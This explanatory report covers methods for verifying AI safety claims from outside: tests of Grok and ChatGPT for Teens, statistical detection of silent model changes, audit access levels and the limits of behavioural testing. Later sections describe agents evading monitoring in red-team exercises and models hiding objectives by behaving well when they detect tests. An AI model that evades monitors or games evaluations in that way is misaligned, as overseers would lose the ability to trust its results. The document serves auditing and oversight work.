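The evidence of how Grok behaved after the announcement is much stronger than the evidence that its behaviour changed. Of 55 attempts, 45 succeeded, which implies a true success rate between about 70% and 90%, allowing only for sampling error. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused identical or nearly identical prompts, so other companies' safeguards could recognise such requests.

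Even so, not every image broke X's promise. Reuters found that the public Grok account no longer produced as many images, which fits the first claim. The images in the test came from the chatbot, where X had promised to block them only in places where they are illegal. The published counts combine American and British prompts, so a reader cannot tell how many images came from places where the block should have applied. Someone who counted all 74 images as failures could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no safeguard, even if it had one that applied only in those places.

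Later reports cover more of Grok's products. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content a think tank analyzed from mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That share doesn't measure how many pictures showed real people, but WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found celebrities and at least one politician in public creations from Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator, in June. Both findings suggest that someone who tested only the public account in January would have overestimated Grok's safeguards.

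### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of prompts, classifiers, settings and interface features that ChatGPT switches on for accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI promised reminders to steer teenagers away from having their homework done for them, and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. It also wrote that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

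On launch day, Torney and Radesky, two members of the institute, published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. They asked how easily a teenager could bypass the homework reminder, how long alerts took to reach parents and how often OpenAI failed to send them. Because they published these questions before testing the new mode, they had less room to pick whichever results looked most dramatic.

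Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a test that follows much of the design above. The institute assessed ChatGPT from 13 July to 17 August, which gave it a baseline ending the day before the launch. From 25 August to 28 September, it reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, after checking that the accounts had the new mode. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period.

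| Announced measure | Before the launch | After the launch | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing openly romantic or sexual role play | ChatGPT refused | ChatGPT refused | The safeguard works but was not new |
| Not implying feelings or encouraging dependence | Friend-like replies | Mostly the same replies, some almost word for word | No visible improvement |
| Homework reminders | No such feature; ChatGPT completed about 80% of assignments | A reminder in 91% of runs with Study mode off, after which ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments | The reminder runs but does not prevent shortcuts |
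| Break reminders | No comparison given | Two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in very long chats | The feature exists but rarely appears |

The homework result shows why a tester should measure both whether a control appears and what happens next. OpenAI had promised to "redirect" teenagers towards its tutoring mode. The reminder does offer that mode, but a teenager can decline and still get the answers. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, OpenAI told the institute it wanted to add a little friction and give teenagers agency. The control is therefore weak by design, and a tester who looked only at the completed assignments could wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not switched it on.

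The institute sent ChatGPT the same 168 prompts before and after the launch, so it could compare the answers directly. The friend-like replies hadn't changed, and ChatGPT told a worried teenager "You don't have to stop talking to me" both times. But OpenAI did add working features, and the institute's clinical reviewers thought some of the new replies about eating disorders were better than the old ones. The unchanged replies support Torney, who told Engadget that he interpreted the launch as a "marketing exercise", but the improvements make that description too sweeping.

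#### Crisis hotlines

Before testing, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The share of replies to those prompts that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Treating the two sets of 201 replies as independent gives a 95% interval for the fall of about 1 to 19 percentage points. Since the prompts were the same each time, a paired comparison could be more precise. For example, if replies to 30 prompts stopped naming a hotline and replies to 10 started, the interval would be about 4 to 16 points. The decline was probably real but may have been small.

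Depending on the score used, a writer could truthfully report that ChatGPT's crisis replies had got worse, stayed the same or improved. The share of replies that offered any professional resource, whether a hotline, a named kind of professional or general medical help, went from 77% to 74%, which could easily be chance. The share that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

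The average also conceals large changes in both directions:

| Topic | Replies naming a hotline before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

If a topic had about 30 prompts, chance could easily explain a fall from 88% to 77%, but not a fall from 63% to 3%. Hotlines nearly disappeared from replies about depression but became common in replies about drugs, so a uniform loosening of one safeguard is unlikely to have caused these changes.

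The cause is harder to establish. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its comparison can't separate the effect of the teen mode from the effect of any change in the underlying model between July and late September. Other results make such a change a serious possibility. Replies became about half as long, their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade on the matched prompts, and follow-up questions almost disappeared. A new model or a general instruction to be brief could explain these changes and some of the missing hotlines. Earlier in the year, a single instruction to write shorter replies had measurably worsened Claude Code's performance.

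Giving adult accounts the same prompts on the same days could have helped separate the explanations. If hotlines had also disappeared from replies to adults, the teen mode probably would not have been the cause. The institute did use several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, but it used them to test whether ChatGPT would recognise their users as children.

OpenAI responded that its own aggregated data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the period, according to The News International's *ChatGPT faces new teen safety warning*. This doesn't contradict the institute's result, because the total could rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or more of them raised a crisis, even if each conversation had become less likely to produce a hotline. OpenAI would need to publish the share of relevant conversations that included a hotline, calculated the same way for both periods.

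#### Parental alerts

When a parent links their account to a teenager's, OpenAI can alert the parent to certain dangers. The institute made more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account and had testers play four teenagers in crisis. Two characters had eating disorders, one was suicidal and one harmed herself. The testers disclosed the danger explicitly and kept talking for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

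OpenAI replied that the testers had not waited long enough. It told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) quotes the company as arguing that tests run too early "would not establish" whether the alerts work as designed. That is correct for any account used within those three hours, because the absence of an alert could mean that the safeguard had not started yet.

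The testers had little chance of knowing about the delay. OpenAI's help page as it stood on 1 August, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention one. In the version saved on 30 November, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available after linking. The delay is also a gap in protection, since a parent who links the accounts because a child is in trouble that evening may get no warning until the next day. OpenAI also listed the use of a linked teenager's chats to improve its models as off by default in August and on by default in November. A tester should therefore save help pages along with the announcement.

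OpenAI's objection does not cover every account. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* reported that some had been linked for more than three hours, and that Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, said several of these "still provided no notifications". Even a few such accounts are informative. If OpenAI's system caught 90% of explicit disclosures and its misses were independent, it would have a one in 10,000 chance of missing four in a row. But the misses may not have been independent. OpenAI also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages, and a single fault could have stopped notifications for all the accounts at once.

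OpenAI announced its eating-disorder alerts on 18 August but did not switch them on until 10 September, 16 days into the institute's second testing period. Conversations about eating disorders before that date could not have triggered an alert. The institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. If so, a general assurance was not enough, and a tester should name each feature and ask for its start date.

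Features can also start at different times in different countries. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not expect to reach all eligible accounts in Australia until 8 September. An Australian tester who began in late August might have found no teen mode. The institute tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, so its findings may not hold elsewhere.

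Parent accounts received four alerts, all during the main tests. Before the launch, an account that sent 541 crisis-level prompts over several weeks produced two alerts, one three hours after the first such disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, an account that sent 251 produced two more, each within an hour of testing on the topic. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, after a staff member has reviewed the conversation. Four alerts are too few to show that OpenAI got faster at notifying parents. Two alerts for 251 prompts also don't show that OpenAI missed the rest, because it may deliberately avoid sending parents repeated alerts about the same crisis.

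The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a disclosure is. If so, a teenager who had used ChatGPT only for homework might trigger no alert in a first crisis. But the accounts that produced alerts had been in use for weeks, so any waiting period after linking would have been long over. The new accounts lacked that history, and some may also have been linked too recently to produce alerts. Except for the few new accounts that had been linked for longer, either the missing history or a waiting period could explain the results.

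Four groups of accounts could separate them:

| | No earlier crisis conversations | Several weeks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Linked for less than three hours | Group A | Group B |
| Linked for at least a day | Group C | Group D |

If only the delay after linking matters, groups C and D should receive alerts and A and B should not. If history matters most, B and D should receive them. The tester would use the same disclosures in every group and watch the parent accounts for at least several days, since one of the earlier alerts took three days to arrive.

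#### Accounts registered to adults

The same difficulty arises with ChatGPT's age prediction, which is supposed to place children in the teen mode even if they have registered as adults. Testers posing as young adolescents sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They mentioned middle school and gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched the accounts to the teen mode.

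This is good evidence that telling ChatGPT one's age doesn't quickly trigger protection. It is weaker evidence that age prediction is switched off, because the system also uses the account's age and pattern of use, which may take longer than a week to build up. To tell whether age prediction is slow or absent, a tester would have to keep the accounts active for several months and record the date of any switch to teen mode. The test would also need accounts belonging to real adults for comparison, since a system that moved everyone into teen mode would pass the children's test.

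## Monitoring a model service for unannounced changes

A before-and-after test requires a known date for the change. To catch an unannounced change, a tester has to keep measuring the product, which can get expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a project called DailyBench ran standard tests on five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

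Researchers have since cut the cost of monitoring to a few dollars a year or less. They send very short prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves one model to software) and look for statistical signs that the model has changed.

### Tracking log probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before picking each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. A probability of 50% gives a logprob of −0.69, and 1% gives −4.6. Some providers return the logprobs of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the reply.

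Logprobs carry much more information than the text does. Suppose an update lowers the chance that a model starts its reply with "Hello" from 60% to 57%. A tester who sees only the text would need about 4,200 replies from before the update and another 4,200 from after it to detect the difference reliably. A tester with logprobs would see the value for "Hello" move from −0.51 to −0.56.

The difficulty is that logprobs fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. A tester therefore has to compare averages, which Chauvin and colleagues do as follows:

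1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output and save the logprobs. Repeat this, for example, ten times.
2. Do the same again later.
3. Average each token's logprob within each set of replies. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest logprob on that list, since the missing value can't be higher.
4. For each token, take the distance between the two averages, ignoring the sign. The mean of these distances is the score.

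In symbols, if aᵢ and bᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i, and there are n tokens, the score is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

For example, three tokens might have averages of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.0 and −3.3 in the second. The distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2.

A permutation test then checks whether 0.2 is more than noise. The tester pools all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten, and calculates S again. If the model hasn't changed, it makes no difference which replies came first, so random splits should often score as high as the real one. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.2, the p-value is 0.012, which is good evidence of a change.

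A one-letter prompt works because training or compressing a model usually changes all of its weights, which affects even replies unrelated to the purpose of the change. Longer prompts, of up to 33 tokens, improved detection by only about one percentage point.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some versions a little further, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared their method with two other methods. The accuracy figure below is the chance that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

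| Method | Accuracy | Cost of a year of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Statistical comparison of 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the advantage in accuracy over the algebra questions is uncertain, though the advantage in cost is clear. All the methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute and changes the weights very slightly. If a company used LoRA to adjust a model's refusals, the change might go undetected.

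### What the method found on live services

The same researchers then sent "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints run by ten providers. They compared each day's replies with those of the day before. Because they had no record of true changes to check against, they used a strict threshold, counting a change only if the score was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

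They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the most stability because the published weights are fixed. Most of the endpoints served open-weight models, which probably explains why most of the changes were there. Among closed models, they flagged one change to Grok 4 at xAI and one to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

They detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which they watched for a combined 6.9 years. At the average rate for all providers, they would have expected about six. OpenAI's endpoints therefore seem to have been more stable than average, as a company that offers pinned versions would want. But the strict rule could have missed small changes, and even for large ones, finding none in 6.9 years is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

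Chauvin and colleagues contacted some providers in mid-2025 about the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method's biggest limitation is access to logprobs. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI provided logprobs in March 2025 and Anthropic did not. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted a newer error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer could still get logprobs from those two models with reasoning switched off. The method is therefore hardest to use on the models whose makers announce the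 highest safety levels.

### Prompts with nearly tied answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method that needs only the text of the reply. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal probabilities.

A model gives each token a score before it calculates probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the token with the highest score. If the top two tokens have scores that differ by d, and the temperature is T, the first is e^(d/T) times as likely as the second. Suppose a small update raises the score of one token by 0.01. Ignoring all other tokens, its probability changes like this:

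| Lead over the other token | At temperature 1 | At temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.01 (a tie) | 50% to 50.2% | 50% to 99.995% |
| From 2 to 2.01 (a clear favourite) | 88.1% to 88.2% | 100% to 100% |

At a very low temperature, a model with one clearly most likely next token picks that token every time, both before and after a tiny update, so the tester learns nothing. If two tokens are tied, the model picks each about half the time, and the same update can make it pick one of them almost every time. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any change to the model grows without limit for prompts that produce a tie and falls to zero for all other prompts.

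Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and fluctuations on the server can change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives. To find prompts that produce these near-ties, a tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most services the researchers tried. The tester records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, then checks a few new replies at regular intervals. If a prompt that used to get two answers now always gets the same one, the model has probably changed.

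In laboratory tests, this method reached an accuracy of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier method that used only text cost $67 a year and reached 0.88. The researchers found suitable prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them: on 29 January, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

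The near-tie method fails when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The method therefore can't be used on many of the strongest products in their normal settings. The tester may also have to find new prompts after every change, because an update can break existing ties and create new ones.

### Testing for a substituted model

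Both tracking methods compare a service with its own past. A substitution test instead checks whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. This matters most for open-weight models, because dozens of companies may host the same one, and a host can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model.

Simple checks for model changes work badly. When Cai and colleagues asked models to identify themselves, the models gave at most their model family and developer, and one line in the system prompt could make them misidentify themselves. The researchers also trained classifiers to distinguish a model's writing from that of a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

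Better tests use a trusted copy of the advertised model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) get one reply to each prompt from the provider and many from a local copy. They score every reply by how predictable its words are to the trusted model, then rank the provider's reply among the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If the ranks bunch together, the provider is probably running something else.

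Honest providers may choose their own temperature or add a system prompt, and either can change the ranks. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that allows for such choices. It scores each reply by how unlikely it is under the trusted copy, relative to that copy's typical output. It then finds the one temperature at which the batch's average score is zero, which removes differences that affect every reply. Replies from a substitute model should still stand out, so the test counts those that still score more than three standard deviations too high. The alarm threshold comes from running the trusted copy under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

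With 200 requests, the test raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a substitute model answered 10% of the requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test was weakest when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with long replies, it detected the older release at most 7% of the time, even when that release answered a quarter of the requests. This is a serious weakness for safety monitoring, because a company that reroutes risky traffic may well use an older release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

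In 79% to 99% of audits, the test also flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt. That provider may have been running the right weights, so a test built to detect substitution can flag an endpoint for other reasons.

All of this requires the model's weights, which are needed to calculate how likely the real model is to give a particular reply. Outsiders don't have the weights of Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's main models, so they could not have used such a test to identify the model behind Google's Deep Think. For closed models, the best available reference is a set of replies that the tester saved earlier. Comparing new replies with these can show that the model has changed since then, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

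### Why an alarm doesn't identify a safeguard

These methods can show that something changed, but not what. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the replies with an earlier set. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed, a change unrelated to safety. In November, nearly every check of another host, DeepInfra, raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by the model's own developer raised none.

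The opposite error, missing a real change, is worse for someone checking safeguards. Changing a classifier's cut-off doesn't alter the main model's weights or logprobs. If the classifier acts only on requests that it flags, it will let the letter "x" through both before and after the change. A tester sending "x" every hour would therefore see no difference even if the company switched off its classifier for biological weapons.

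The table is a rough guide to what each kind of probe could detect. Its last column refers to a fixed panel of harmless prompts close to a restricted subject.

| Change | Short probes such as "x" | Panel of borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Usually | If it affects refusals |
| New system prompt | Often, if the probe goes through the same product | If it affects refusals |
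| New classifier cut-off | No | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| New rule for rerouting flagged requests | No | Only if the panel triggers it and the replies look different |
| New hardware or server software | Often | Rarely |
| Exemption for another customer | No | No |
| Monitoring of past traffic | No | No |

### A panel of borderline prompts

A tester could assemble 200 harmless questions about topics such as vaccine production, laboratory safety and the history of epidemics, and send them regularly from the same kind of account. The most useful questions score close to the classifier's cut-off, because a small change in the cut-off can determine whether they get through. A harmless question that scores 0.65 gets through when the cut-off is 0.7 but not when it is 0.6, while one that scores 0.05 gets through in both cases.

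The tester can find these prompts with a pilot run, but then needs to run them again to set a new baseline. The service will have refused some of them by chance in the pilot, so their refusal rate will tend to fall in the next run even if the safeguard has not changed.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, used a panel of this kind with 141 prompts about protein design, in matched sets of three. The three prompts in each set give the same task but differ in where the protein comes from: an ordinary human source, a dangerous germ, or an organism or toxin under special controls. They sent every prompt five times to each of 19 models, including three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

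Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. With Opus 4.7, refusals of the harmless prompts rose from 33% to 77%. Judged by the majority of the five replies to each prompt, 23 prompts switched to being refused and none switched the other way. All three versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so a panel of only those prompts would have missed the change.

Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 as a new model, so this change was not unannounced, but a tester would look for the same pattern to detect an unannounced change. The test also couldn't separate the model's behavior from the effects of the filters around it. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals fell into the safety policy category, which suggests a filter with standard messages, but Weidener and colleagues attribute the result only to the service as a whole.

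Here is how the arithmetic works with invented numbers. A panel of 200 prompts gets 8 false refusals in the first run and 18 in a later one, so the rate goes from 4% to 9%. The combined rate is 6.5%, and a standard test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

(0.09 − 0.04) / √(2 × 0.065 × 0.935 / 200) ≈ 2.03

This gives a p-value of about 0.04. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 25.

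Since both runs use the same prompts, the tester should also make a paired comparison, as with the crisis-hotline replies, by counting how many prompts switched in each direction. If ten prompts became refusals and none went the other way, an exact test on the switches gives a p-value of 0.002. If 18 became refusals and all 8 that were refused in the first run got answers in the second, the p-value is 0.08. The total number of refusals in each run is the same in both cases, but the first case is much better evidence of a change.

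### Correcting for repeated tests

A p-value of 0.04 means little if the tester runs the panel every day and reports only the most striking result. If the company changes nothing, a tester who runs the panel daily at the 5% level and publishes every alarm will still falsely accuse it of a change, on average, 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 times in 30 days.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 30 tests, each result needs a p-value below 0.0017. The jump from 8 refusals to 18 would no longer be statistically significant, and the tester would need to see an increase to about 26. The tester also has to decide in advance how many tests to run, so this correction doesn't suit monitoring without an end date.

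*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a method based on betting, which remains valid however often the tester checks the results. One intended user is a regulator who approves a model and then has to check through an API that it still behaves the same way.

A simplified version works for the panel. Suppose the tester knows from long experience that the refusal rate is 4%, and wants to notice a rise to 9%. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by 0.09 / 0.04 = 2.25 after each refusal and by 0.91 / 0.96 ≈ 0.948 after each answer. If the rate is still 4%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

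0.04 × (0.09 / 0.04) + 0.96 × (0.91 / 0.96) = 0.09 + 0.91 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, and the chance that the dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5%. If a tester raises an alarm only at $20, that is also the maximum chance of a false alarm over the whole project. One day with 18 refusals would multiply the money by about 129 and trigger the alarm at once.

But each ordinary day with 8 refusals multiplies the money by about 0.02. After a quiet month almost nothing is left, and the bet would take a long time to recover after a real change. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points to an older approach from factory quality control, in which the alarm goes off when a running statistic passes a threshold. In the betting version, the tester starts each day by topping the money up to $1 if it has fallen below that. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, but an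 alarm set at $365 will go off falsely at most about once a year on average.

With that threshold, a jump to 18 refusals a day would trigger the alarm on the second day. A rise to 13 a day would multiply the money by only about 1.7 each day and take 11 days to trigger it. The tester has to accept more false alarms or a longer wait, or pay for a larger panel.

Richter and colleagues also let the tester choose how much change to ignore, which is useful because a regulator wouldn't want an alarm each time a provider replaced a chip. In their trials on toxic language, the test detected even the least altered models almost 80% of the time using up to 2,000 replies, and kept false alarms below 5%.

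### Providers that recognise or block probes

An account that sends "x" every hour is easy to recognise. Chauvin and colleagues point out that a provider could give such requests consistent replies while changing the model for everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe a similar risk, that a provider could detect well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model. Either trick could create inconsistencies that other tests might find, and being caught would probably embarrass a company more than an undisclosed update would.

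A provider can also restrict testers' requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, this would raise the cost of hourly sampling from $0.14 a year to at most about $1.70, so it is a minor obstacle. Withholding logprobs is a much bigger one, but companies have a legitimate reason to be careful with them, because researchers have used this kind of data to work out confidential details of a model's design.

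Zhu and colleagues use realistic questions and send each one only once so that their prompts are harder to single out. Repeating the same 200 questions every day makes a panel easier to recognize, so the tester can keep the questions private, mix them with everyday requests and replace 20 of them each month, comparing only the questions that two runs share.

A borderline panel may also trigger the stricter safeguards that some services apply to suspicious accounts. Before concluding from a rise in refusals that the company has changed its safeguards for everyone, the tester should rerun the panel from an account that has never sent it.

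## What outsiders can verify with inside access

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, the discovery led the company to revise its past risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. An outside tester could have caught such a gap only if their own requests fell into it. If the classifiers had stopped checking some traffic, an engineer at the company could have found out on the first day by comparing the list of requests with the list of classifier results.

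Companies sometimes let auditors or researchers see such records. How much these outsiders can establish depends on which records they get, who selects the records and how much they may publish.

### Records that settle a claim

| Claim | Why outside tests can't settle it | Record that would |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved people can reach the weights | The model replies in the same way whoever holds a copy | Permission lists, access logs from the storage systems, and records of data leaving the network |
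| The company monitors its staff and internal agents | Outsiders have no account on the internal systems | A count of all sessions from the system that starts them, matched against the monitor's log |
| Only vetted customers are exempt | Another customer's exemption doesn't affect the tester | The list of exempt accounts, with dates, reasons and their share of traffic |
| The classifier runs on every request | A tester sees one account at a few moments | The request log matched against the classifier's log, minute by minute |
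| Nobody has loosened the cut-off | Small changes take thousands of prompts to detect | The configuration history, with each old and new value, the date and the person responsible |

Most of these checks compare records from two systems. A classifier's log lists only the requests that reached the classifier, so the log looks complete even when half the traffic bypassed the classifier.

Suppose a service handles 50 million requests a day and the classifier's log contains 49 million. Coverage is 98%, but the danger depends on where the missing million came from. If brief overloads caused the classifier to miss requests at random, each harmful request has a 2% chance of going unchecked. If the missing million are all the requests from one partner's cloud platform, everyone on that platform has been using the model without a classifier. An auditor therefore needs coverage for each product and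 type of customer, as well as the average.

Anthropic has published some figures on how it monitors its internal agents, AI systems that do research and engineering work for the company. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 of them were at work at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic said that a monitor checked all their actions on that platform before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system searches the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. People look at about 50 of those.

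The 100% figure is unusually specific, but it covers only one platform. An auditor would ask how much agent work runs elsewhere, which Anthropic could answer from its computing cluster records. The low rate of blocks is also hard to interpret, because the agents may rarely do anything dangerous or the monitor may miss it when they do.

To tell these apart, someone has to attack the monitor. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in three weeks of attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, according to METR's list of publications. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, conducted with the research group Redwood Research. The testers found ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models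 learn by trial and error, when the testing began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit need to know how far the auditor relied on the company's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. They want outside auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims using secure access to confidential information, such as model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The amount of access would depend on the audit's scope and level of assurance.

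| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly findings about a particular system | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements | Findings about risks across the company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
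| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Findings about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is deceiving the auditor | Ruling out deception that would materially change the findings | Not yet feasible |

For a classifier, the levels might work like this. At AAL-1, the company demonstrates the classifier and provides a summary of its coverage. At AAL-2, the auditor examines the request logs and configuration history and questions the engineers. At AAL-3, the auditor might have a permanent connection to the systems that produce the logs. At AAL-4, the auditor would also need evidence that the company could not have faked, even if its managers and engineers had agreed to lie.

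An audit at AAL-1 can still expose honest mistakes, which probably include most gaps in coverage, but it offers little protection against a company that wants to mislead. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its reviewing practices would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state the conditions it depends on and lapse when those no longer hold. An auditor might certify that a classifier covers a product as long as the version, the cut-off and the routing rules stay the same. Automated checks would monitor those settings, and a change to any of them would suspend the finding until the auditor had reviewed it.

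Auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for access and often for payment. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to audit the auditors. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and stand to benefit if the field grows, but the weaknesses the paper describes in current practice are consistent with what METR has said about its own work.

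### What behavioural tests can't establish

More thorough testing may not let auditors avoid these difficulties. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of testing would be enough to verify some claims, such as that a model has no hidden objective or that it doesn't deceive its users.

If a model has a hidden objective but behaves perfectly whenever it detects a test, it will produce the same test results as a model with no such objective. An auditor therefore cannot use those results to tell the two models apart.

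Probabilities make the argument more precise. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the tests. The model passes. The auditor's new estimate depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would also have passed:

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes | Estimate after it passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
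| 50% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

A clean test result is some evidence that a model lacks a hidden objective, unless a model with that objective would hide it perfectly. If such a model would often slip up, a clean result is informative. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how well models can recognise tests, which the tests themselves may not reveal. Seth and Sankarapu point to experiments in which models distinguished tests from real use, so an auditor can't assume that slips would be common.

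They call an assurance fragile if nobody independent can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, though the claim may still be true. They also define an "audit gap" between the access that a law or policy assumes and the access that independent checkers can get. Their scale of access starts with testing behaviour, then moves to reading documents, partial access to the model, full access to its weights, and finally access from within the state.

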